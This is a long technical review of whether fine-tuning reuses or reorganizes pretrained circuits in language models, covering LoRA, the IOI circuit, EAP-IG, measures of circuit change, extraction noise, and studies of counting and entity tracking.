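# Training duration and dataset size as triggers for reorganizing pretrained circuits

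## Fine-tuning, circuits and the hypothesis about duration and data

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned something useful. For a language model, the earlier and much larger round of training is called pretraining. Developers give the model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. By the end of pretraining, the parameters implement mechanisms for many tasks, and fine-tuning starts from those mechanisms.

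Researchers don't yet know what fine-tuning does to pretrained circuits. One hypothesis is that a short run on a small dataset leaves them in place, while a long run eventually reorganizes them, perhaps suddenly.

### Ways to continue training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. It raises the sum of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the log-probability of each response token given the prompt and the response so far. Continued pretraining still trains the model to predict the next token in plain documents, as in the original pretraining, and the only change is the documents.

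The term "fine-tuning" covers training runs of very different sizes. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024) restricts it to training on a smaller dataset than in pretraining, with a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models that DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples, many times more than a small task-specific run would use.

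Methods also differ in which parameters they may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. If $W_0$ is a pretrained matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

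LoRA freezes $W_0$, but the term it adds, $BAx$, can still change the computation by strengthening, redirecting or cancelling what $W_0x$ contributes. LoRA limits the change to each matrix to $r$ independent directions, so a mechanism that survives it might not survive full fine-tuning of the same length.

### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their output to the stream. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

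$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component in layer 2 can write something to it that a component in layer 9 reads.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each available position, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. Separate matrices determine what it copies and how it writes the result. Fine-tuning could therefore change which positions a head reads from without changing what it copies, or the reverse. An MLP layer processes each position separately by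 applying a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix. Researchers often find that MLP layers transform features or retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

### What a circuit is

These contributions add together, so a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the output changes. Researchers can use this method to look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task.

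The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs this task. Three main groups of heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

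- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They read that signal and alter the queries of the next group, steering its attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it, which raises its logit.

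The full circuit has 26 heads, including some in supporting roles. In graph terms, the heads are nodes, and the path from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query is an edge. Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To test whether the circuit performs the task, the researchers knock out everything outside it. A knockout replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is which but keeps the grammar. They then check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether it omits any important heads, and whether it includes any unnecessary ones. Their circuit failed the hardest of these tests. GPT-2 small also has backup name mover heads, which take over the copying only when the regular ones are knocked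 out. A published circuit is a well-supported but incomplete description of the mechanism, so any comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning is also incomplete.

Suppose someone now fine-tunes GPT-2 small on thousands of IOI sentences and the logit difference grows. The same name movers may attend to "Mary" more strongly. This is reuse, in which fine-tuning keeps the pretrained circuit's algorithm and changes only its strength, its inputs or what is read from it. The alternative is reorganization, in which fine-tuning changes which components do the task, how they are connected, or the algorithm they run. For example, different heads may take over the copying, or the connections between the groups may change. If every training sentence named the recipient first, as the example does, the model could also learn to copy the first name and stop checking for duplicates. The model's answers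 to the training sentences could be identical in all these cases.

### Steps, epochs and the two meanings of "more training"

A training run is a sequence of steps, or updates. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient (the direction of parameter change that would increase the error fastest), and an optimizer moves the parameters the other way. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass over the fine-tuning dataset. The number of unique examples is the number of distinct examples in that dataset, ignoring repeats. The update budget is the total number of updates, which equals epochs times unique examples, divided by batch size.

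"Longer training" and "more data" are therefore different variables, as one line of arithmetic shows:

100 epochs × 3,200 examples ÷ 32 per batch = 10,000 updates = 1 epoch × 320,000 examples ÷ 32 per batch

Two fine-tuning runs can be equally long even if one uses a hundred times as many unique examples as the other. Many experiments, however, change training duration and dataset size together. An experimenter who always trains for three epochs and enlarges the dataset from 3,200 to 320,000 examples also raises the number of updates from 300 to 30,000. If the circuit changes, either the additional data or the longer training could be the cause.

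Epoch counts also don't transfer well between papers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network for 40,000 epochs, but every batch contained the whole training set of about 3,830 examples, so one epoch was one step. With batches of 32, 40,000 steps would be about 334 epochs.

Even the update budget does not settle how far the parameters travel, because that depends on the optimizer. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $\hat m$, and of its square, $\hat v$, and divides one by the square root of the other. A single step then moves a parameter by roughly $\eta$ or less, whatever the size of the gradient. Most practitioners add weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*,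 separated this pull from Adam's rescaling, giving the variant called AdamW:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for large language models. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used a $\lambda$ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001 in most of their experiments on small networks.

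At the settings of Power and colleagues, a weight that receives no gradient loses half its size in about 700 steps. In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the same weight needs about 700,000 steps. If decay is what eventually dismantles an old mechanism, most fine-tuning runs end long before it has time to do so. Decay shrinks the pretrained weights themselves under full fine-tuning, but under LoRA it can act only on $A$ and $B$, so it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state.

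### Two claims, and what would refute them

The hypothesis is really two claims, and either could be true without the other.

*Early preservation* is the claim that after a short fine-tuning run on a small dataset, the model still performs the task with its pretrained circuit, which is reuse in the terms above. The claim applies only to tasks for which pretraining produced a circuit. Reorganization in such a run would count against it, for instance if after a few hundred updates the original name movers no longer mattered to IOI and other heads did the copying. The change would have to be larger than the difference between two extractions of the circuit from the same unchanged model. A fall in accuracy would not be enough, since a model can stop giving an answer while the circuit that computes it stays intact.

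*Late reorganization* is the claim that the pretrained circuit eventually changes in kind if training continues. A run counts against this claim if the model still uses the pretrained circuit long after it has fitted its training data. But the claim sets no time limit, so a defender can always reply that the run was too short. It becomes testable only when someone specifies a threshold of training duration or dataset size beyond which a stated measure of the mechanism changes in kind or in rate.

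The stronger version, in which the change is sudden, is easier to refute. Slow change spread over the whole run would refute it, even if the circuit ended up completely different. A burst of reorganization in the first few steps would also refute it, because the change would come too early. If circuits change when the number of unique examples rises but the number of updates stays fixed, duration cannot be the only trigger.

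### Where the claims came from

The idea of early preservation grew out of fine-tuning studies from 2023 and 2024. In work first presented at a 2023 workshop as *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about entity tracking, the ability to track which object is in which box.

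The idea of late reorganization comes from research on grokking, the name Power and colleagues gave to generalization that arrives long after a model has fitted its training data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes the strong claim that a network can stay on a long plateau "before abruptly reorganizing internally". Nanda and colleagues argue instead that the new mechanism forms gradually before the jump in test accuracy. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) cite research on grokking as their reason for looking for phase transitions during fine-tuning.

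Applying the grokking results to fine-tuning is a conjecture, though. The classic grokking experiments start from random parameters, so there is no pretrained circuit to reorganize. They also define generalization by held-out examples of one narrow task. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that this definition does not carry over directly to a model pretrained on general text.

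### Why the answer matters

Developers use fine-tuning to stop models from producing harmful output. If pretrained circuits survive the early stages of fine-tuning, a short run may suppress a dangerous capability but leave its mechanism intact. Jain and colleagues warn that a later user could then accidentally undo the suppression by fine-tuning the model on an apparently unrelated task. Longer training may dismantle the capability itself if it reorganizes those circuits. Otherwise, it may only suppress the capability more firmly.

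The same uncertainty affects anyone who wants to apply findings from a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to its fine-tuned successors. Tsatsos considers an auditor who has trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect harmful requests. Using the probe unchanged on a successor assumes that the successor represents harmfulness in nearly the same way as the base model, which Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption. Reusing a circuit diagram requires a similar assumption about components and connections. Tsatsos cites the studies by Jain, Prakash and their colleagues as a reason to expect preservation, but adds that distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, is a heavier intervention than the fine-tuning they examined.

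## What counts as reorganizing a circuit, and how it is measured

Further training can change a pretrained circuit in four ways: the same components can act more strongly, new components can take over an existing function, existing components can form new connections, or the model can switch to a new algorithm. Greater strength alone counts as reuse, and the other three changes count as reorganization. Real cases are harder to classify, partly because circuit-finding methods often return different circuits for the same unchanged model.

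### Four kinds of change

Some of the best examples come from pretraining, where researchers can compare many saved checkpoints of one model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement in Pythia, a family of open language models released with such checkpoints. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so it has to carry the information that "keys" is plural past "cabinet" to the verb's position. Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, got 99.0% of these sentence pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps, and its circuit kept changing between those two points.

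A change in how strongly components contribute can look like a change in which components are used. Yao and colleagues estimated how many MLP neurons at the subject position account for half of the agreement behavior. They found 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 were among the earlier 42. The overlap between the two sets is 21/42 = 0.5, even though no new neurons joined. This counts as reuse unless the other 21 neurons stopped contributing altogether.

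Early in training, two attention heads in Pythia-1b carried the number information to the verb position, and by the end a third head did so instead. This is reorganization because a different component performed the same function. Backup heads are a harder case. If fine-tuning weakened the regular name movers in GPT-2 small and the backup name movers took over, no head would have gained a new function, but this would still count as reorganization because different heads would be doing the task.

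At the level of neurons, the change in Pythia-1b looks like rewiring, because some neurons stayed relevant to agreement throughout training but switched the head they wrote to. A researcher may therefore report new components or new connections depending on whether they treat heads or neurons as the components. Both count as reorganization, but a claim about either has to specify which unit it uses.

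The deepest change to a circuit is a switch to a new algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a synthetic task with two rules. A cue determines whether the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query in the prompt and copy the token that followed it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. When the prompt agrees with the table, both rules give the same answer, but ablations showed that the models relied on different groups of components for each rule. Fine-tuning that moved a task from copying to lookup would be a clear case of reorganization.

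Reorganization is less clear-cut when a model already has several algorithms for a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports signs that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, adds numbers by different routes depending on how many digits each has. Fine-tuning might lead it to use one existing route for sums that it used to handle by another. This would still count as reorganization, even though training built no new algorithm, because the definition concerns how the model does the task.

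The distinction affects whether an explanation of a base model can be reused. If different heads come to carry out the same algorithm, the circuit diagram is out of date but the explanation still holds, whereas a change in the algorithm invalidates both.

### Extracting a circuit with EAP-IG

Researchers traced the IOI circuit largely by hand, which is impractical for a long series of checkpoints. The direct way to automate the search is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces what one component sends to another with the value from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, or edges, so testing them one at a time is slow. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a faster five-step approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

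1. Prepare pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. For IOI, the corrupted sentence replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that neither of the first two names stands out. Choose a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and take its negative as the loss $L$.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the output of every component $u$: $z_u$ for the clean input and $z'_u$ for the corrupted one.
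3. Blend the two inputs. If $x$ and $x'$ are their embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), move from $x'$ to $x$ in $m$ equal steps. At each step, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every receiving component $v$.
4. Average the gradients and score each edge from $u$ to $v$:

$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

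5. Average the scores over the dataset, select a fixed number of edges by absolute score, and discard any component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge.

The first factor is the change in $u$'s output when the model's input changes. The second is the sensitivity of the loss to a change in $v$'s input. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried the corrupted value. The older method, plain edge attribution patching, takes the gradient only at the clean input, where the loss may be flat even though the edge matters. Averaging the gradient along the path avoids this problem. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the older method found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

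Step 5 causes most of the problems in comparing checkpoints. It turns continuous scores into a decision to keep or drop each edge, and the researcher chooses the cutoff. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept 5% in their study of fine-tuning on arithmetic, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*.

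### Measures of change and their blind spots

**Faithfulness** is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces when every edge outside it carries corrupted values. Hanna and colleagues calculate it as

$$F = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $c$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the whole model's performance on clean inputs and $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones. Faithfulness shows whether an extraction worked. It does not show whether anything changed, since the circuits before and after fine-tuning can both be faithful to their own models and have little in common.

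A more informative test keeps the pretrained circuit's edges in the fine-tuned model and corrupts all the others. Hanna and colleagues ran the equivalent test between tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it between types of input. If those edges are still enough to perform the task, the model does not depend on new components or connections, though it could use the old ones to run a new algorithm. The test has to keep only the circuit's edges, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

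**Circuit overlap** is the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either circuit. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges before fine-tuning and 100 afterwards, and 20 of them are replacements. The circuits share 80 edges, and 120 edges appear in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{80}{80+20+20} = \frac{80}{120} \approx 0.67.$$

The 20 lost edges might be the ones that connect the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, in which case the circuit now works differently. They might instead be the weakest 20, with scores of about 0.0101, replaced by edges that used to score 0.0099. A 2% change in scores is enough to swap them, and the model would compute almost exactly what it did before. The overlap is also 0.67 if the circuit keeps all 100 edges and gains 50.

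Moderate overlap is also a poor guide to function. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other gems"). The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

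**Node and edge change rates** measure turnover between consecutive checkpoints. Wang, Hu and colleagues define the rate over $n$ intervals as

$$R = 100\% \times \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n\,S_0},$$

where $d_i$ counts the nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit during interval $i$, and $S_0$ is how many the circuit had at the start. An edge that leaves at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts twice, even though the first and last circuits may be identical. Wang, Hu and colleagues found edge rates two to three times as high as node rates. Part of that gap is built into the measure, because a node can lose most of its edges and still belong to the circuit.

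**Circuit distance** does without a cutoff. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, add up the changes in the effect of every edge between parameter states $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'} \right|.$$

$I_{ij}$ is the size of the change in the output when a researcher patches the edge from $i$ to $j$. Chen and colleagues sum the absolute differences in $I_{ij}$ across edges and rescale the total so that tasks are comparable. Edges that swap places near a cutoff barely affect this distance, but it doesn't distinguish changes in which edges matter from changes in how much they matter. Before rescaling, it is 0.6 both when one edge falls from 0.3 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 0.3, and when a single edge rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Because $I_{ij}$ ignores sign, an edge that switches from helping the right answer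 to opposing it equally strongly adds nothing to the distance.

**Circuit stability** compares circuits within one model. Sun gives every edge $e$ an importance $c(e)$, the average rise in loss when a researcher ablates that edge alone, and then compares the importance rankings for two subtasks, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sun split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Treating subtasks as equivalent when their correlation was at least 0.6 gave roughly five families in Gemma-2-2B. Sums with a longer first operand and sums with a longer second operand fell into different families, and in some cases swapping the operands changed accuracy by more than 20%.

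Chen and colleagues use the same correlation differently. Their $s$ and $s'$ are random samples, each containing 20% of the task's data, so the correlation measures how consistently the data produce the same ranking. Neither use compares a model with an earlier checkpoint. A circuit could move to entirely different heads between two checkpoints and have a stability of 0.95 at both. The rankings also include every edge, and as Hanna and colleagues point out, most edges are nearly irrelevant to the task.

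Chen and colleagues use "reorganization" only when distance is large and stability is low. When both are high, they describe a settled mechanism that is moving to new components. That move also counts as reorganization under the broader definition used for the four kinds of change.

**Cross-model activation patching**, which Prakash and colleagues used to study entity tracking, compares two models on the same input. A researcher inserts one component's output from the fine-tuned model at the same place in the base model and checks whether the base model improves. If it does, that component accounts for part of the gain, and the base model's later layers can already use its new output, which is evidence that fine-tuning reused those layers. The test does not explain why the output improved, because the cause may lie in earlier layers. A failed patch is ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have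 changed both the format of the component's output and the later layers that use it.

| Measure | Greater strength | New components | New connections | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the circuit's own model | No | No | No | No |
| Old circuit tested in the new model | No | Yes, if the model depends on them | Yes, if the model depends on them | Only if it needs other edges |
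| Circuit overlap | No, but can mistake it for replacement | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses other edges |
| Node and edge change rates | No, but can mistake it for replacement | Yes, from nodes | Yes, from edges | Only if it uses other edges |
| Circuit distance | Yes | Yes, mixed with strength | Yes, mixed with strength | Only if edge effects change |
| Circuit stability | No | No | No | Only a hint, if two algorithms coexist |
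| Cross-model activation patching | Yes | Yes, if the base model can read their output | No | No |

None of these measures identifies a new algorithm by itself. To identify one, researchers have to work out what the components do, as in the original IOI study, or swap internal representations between conditions and check that the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

### How much circuits differ when the model has not changed

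Any measure that compares extracted circuits is affected by noise in the extraction. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each task's dataset 100 times and extracted a circuit from each sample, using GPT-2 small, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and its instruction-tuned version. The average overlap between circuits from the same model was 0.56. Part of this variation reflects real differences between inputs, because an edge's effect varied between inputs by about half its mean even when the researchers measured effects exactly instead of estimating them from gradients. The cutoff for including edges then turns small differences in scores into different circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

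Analysis settings can matter even more. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method combined scores across inputs and how it corrupted activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was only 0.086. But the two circuits had only 10 and 28 edges, so the overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger had contained the smaller.

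Better methods reduce the noise somewhat. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a variant called CEAP whose circuits are at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. It also shows that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. Better scoring will not remove these differences, so a before-and-after comparison needs to use the same templates both times.

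Two circuits extracted from the same model can differ when only the input sample changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this in five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. They used ACDC, which removes edges one by one when doing so barely changes the output. Two extractions from fresh samples of the same kind of input overlapped by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.59 in the next smallest and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap of 0.67 in the worked example would therefore be unremarkable in four of the five models.

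Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits separately for rare and common words. The circuits differed but worked almost interchangeably, and edges found for only one frequency range helped nearly as much on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The same procedure did find a difference in function in the small transformers trained on copying and table lookup, so it can detect a change of algorithm.

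*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies several defensible choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the performance measure, the circuit size and the prompts. At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42, but their functional agreement was only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who mostly kept one method and changed its inputs. Circuits from a single procedure may be different samples of one mechanism, but that can't be assumed of circuits from different procedures. A fine-tuning study therefore can't usefully compare circuits across checkpoints if it changes its extraction settings between them.

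### High overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap also needs a baseline for comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, from five models. They tested whether the same components recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others (specificity). When the components were whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent but barely specific. In the median case under EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered 89% of the circuit for a single example. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

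Most tasks use the same large components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a component overlap of 0.56. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits extracted for the same task by two different methods had a lower overlap of 0.23.

A component overlap of 0.56 between a pretrained and a fine-tuned circuit would be weak evidence of preservation, because the fine-tuned circuit would resemble the old one no more than a circuit for addition resembles one for an unrelated task. A fairer test would measure whether the fine-tuned circuit is closer to the pretrained circuit for its own task than to circuits for other tasks. Edge overlap separates circuits for different tasks better than component overlap does. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found component overlaps of at least 0.25 for every pair of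 tasks, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15.

Neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary widely between examples of it. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own neurons did 29 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A study that compares neuron circuits from a few examples before and after fine-tuning will therefore find large differences whatever the training did.

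### Circuits change during ordinary pretraining

The components of a circuit also change during pretraining. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. An induction head continues repeated patterns by attending to "B" and copying it when "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others.

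All three models had induction heads early in training, but many of their later induction heads were different ones. The overlap between the heads that first passed the test and those that passed it at the end was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Pythia and OLMoE lost strong early heads and gained new ones. OLMo lost none, so its low overlap came entirely from heads that joined later. These circuits contained only a handful of heads, so adding or removing one changes the overlap a lot. Xu also had only one training run of each model.

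Some heads that failed the later test still contributed to induction, though others did not. In Pythia, three early heads became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever it is. Removing them early in training lowered accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made no meaningful difference. In OLMoE, one early head stopped copying but began to detect repeated tokens, an earlier step in induction. Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss when total accuracy was only 4–5%, so the head had changed its role but remained in the circuit. Xu's figures therefore exaggerate the turnover among the heads that induction depends on, at least in OLMoE.

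This seems at odds with the earlier conclusion of Tigges and colleagues (2024) that the algorithms stay the same during pretraining. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also found that different heads may carry out the same step at different times. Both studies, like Yao and colleagues' work on agreement, suggest that new components take over an existing function. The evidence for a constant algorithm is somewhat coarser than the evidence for changing heads, because Tigges and colleagues studied whole heads, and a head can keep its general role while the signals it carries change.

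A fine-tuning study that reports new heads under an unchanged algorithm has therefore found a change that also occurs during pretraining, though the speed of the change may still be informative. Pythia's induction heads turned over between about 6 billion and 300 billion training tokens. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 updates, each on 32 examples of 100 tokens, covers 32 million tokens, about 9,000 times fewer. If such a run replaced two thirds of a circuit's heads, it would be reorganizing the model far faster than pretraining did. In continued pretraining on tens of billions of tokens, the same turnover might be ordinary. The natural control is a second copy of the model, trained on the original kind of text for the same number of updates at the same learning rate.

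## Short fine-tuning on small datasets

Several studies have found that pretrained circuits still operate after fine-tuning, as early preservation predicts. It is much less clear that the circuits survived because the training was short or the dataset small. Two of these studies used roughly a million training examples, and the circuits survived in those too.

### A wrapper over an old capability

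Jain and colleagues worked with small models whose abilities they could control. They pretrained a transformer with about three million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Tokens at the start of each string named a task, such as counting the letter "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count "b", for 10,000 steps with 96 strings per batch. In some runs, every training string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer without counting "b" at all:

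$$\text{count}(b) = \text{count}(a) + 1.$$

A model that takes this shortcut keeps its old counting mechanism and adds a small step after it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. This is reuse because the model changes only what it reads from the circuit.

Some of these models soon stopped giving correct answers when asked to count "a". The loss was worst when questions about "b" had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut always worked. To check whether the ability remained inside the model, the researchers deleted the neurons that contributed most to errors in counting "a". After fine-tuning at the smaller of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough for the model to count "a" well again, though its accuracy on "b" fell. In most runs, linear probes on the residual stream could also still recover the number of "a"s.

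Another test was to revive the ability by training the model to count "a" again. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had often included counting "b", and about 3,000 if it rarely had. A comparison model that had only learned to count "b" needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is not large, so for models that rarely saw "b" counted in pretraining, the pruning and probing results are stronger evidence than the revival.

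Jain and colleagues found a clearer contrast in a 91-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned it to leave out plot twists even when the prompt asked for one, which cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share rose to 56%. A control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300.

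The learning rate could decide whether the old mechanism survived. To see this directly, the researchers used models that they had compiled from a hand-written program, so they knew the algorithm in advance. One of these models counted "a" by attending to every "a" in the string. They fine-tuned it to count "b", again for 10,000 steps:

- At a learning rate of 0.001, the model went on attending to "a" and never learned to attend to "b".
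- At 0.01, it attended to both letters, and a little retraining brought the old ability back.
- At 0.1, the old ability did not come back.

Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading off the fifth. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank, a learning rate of 0.0001 left the sorting intact and changed only which position the model read. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 could destroy the sorting step. When the training data contained no shortcut, accuracy on the new task was 91% at the lowest rate, 29% at 0.001 and 53% at 0.01. Much of the change at the higher rates therefore damaged the model without producing a new circuit that worked.

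These counting and sorting runs all lasted 10,000 steps, so they show how preservation depends on the learning rate but not how it depends on duration. They are also not examples of small-data training, since each model processed 960,000 strings (96 per step), counting any repeats.

### Entity tracking after a million arithmetic problems

Prakash and colleagues studied the same question in a full-sized language model. In their task, the model reads a list of seven objects in seven lettered boxes and must name the contents of one box. In Llama-7B, they traced the answer to a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The circuit finds the right object's position in the list, passes that position to the final token, and uses it to fetch the object.

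They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic data using LoRA, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data using full fine-tuning. *Goat* (2023) describes that dataset as around a million synthetic question-answer pairs. The base model solved 66% of the box problems and Vicuna solved 67%, while both arithmetic models solved 82%.

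Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit was still responsible by keeping its 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replacing the output of every other head with an average. The circuit alone reached 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. Random sets of 72 heads solved almost nothing. The close match between Goat and FLoat means that LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes was not what protected the circuit.

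The algorithm also stayed the same. The researchers copied the output of selected heads from one prompt into another that had different boxes and a different answer position. If the heads carry a position, the model should then name the object in the second prompt that is at the first prompt's answer position. All four models did this, and each group of heads kept its role.

The researchers used cross-model activation patching to locate the source of the improvement. Inserting the output of Goat's or FLoat's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model, but these heads output the answer itself. The heads that pass on the position are a better test, because the base model still has to use the position to find the object. Patching them also raised accuracy substantially, so the base model's own fetching heads could use the improved signal without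 any further training.

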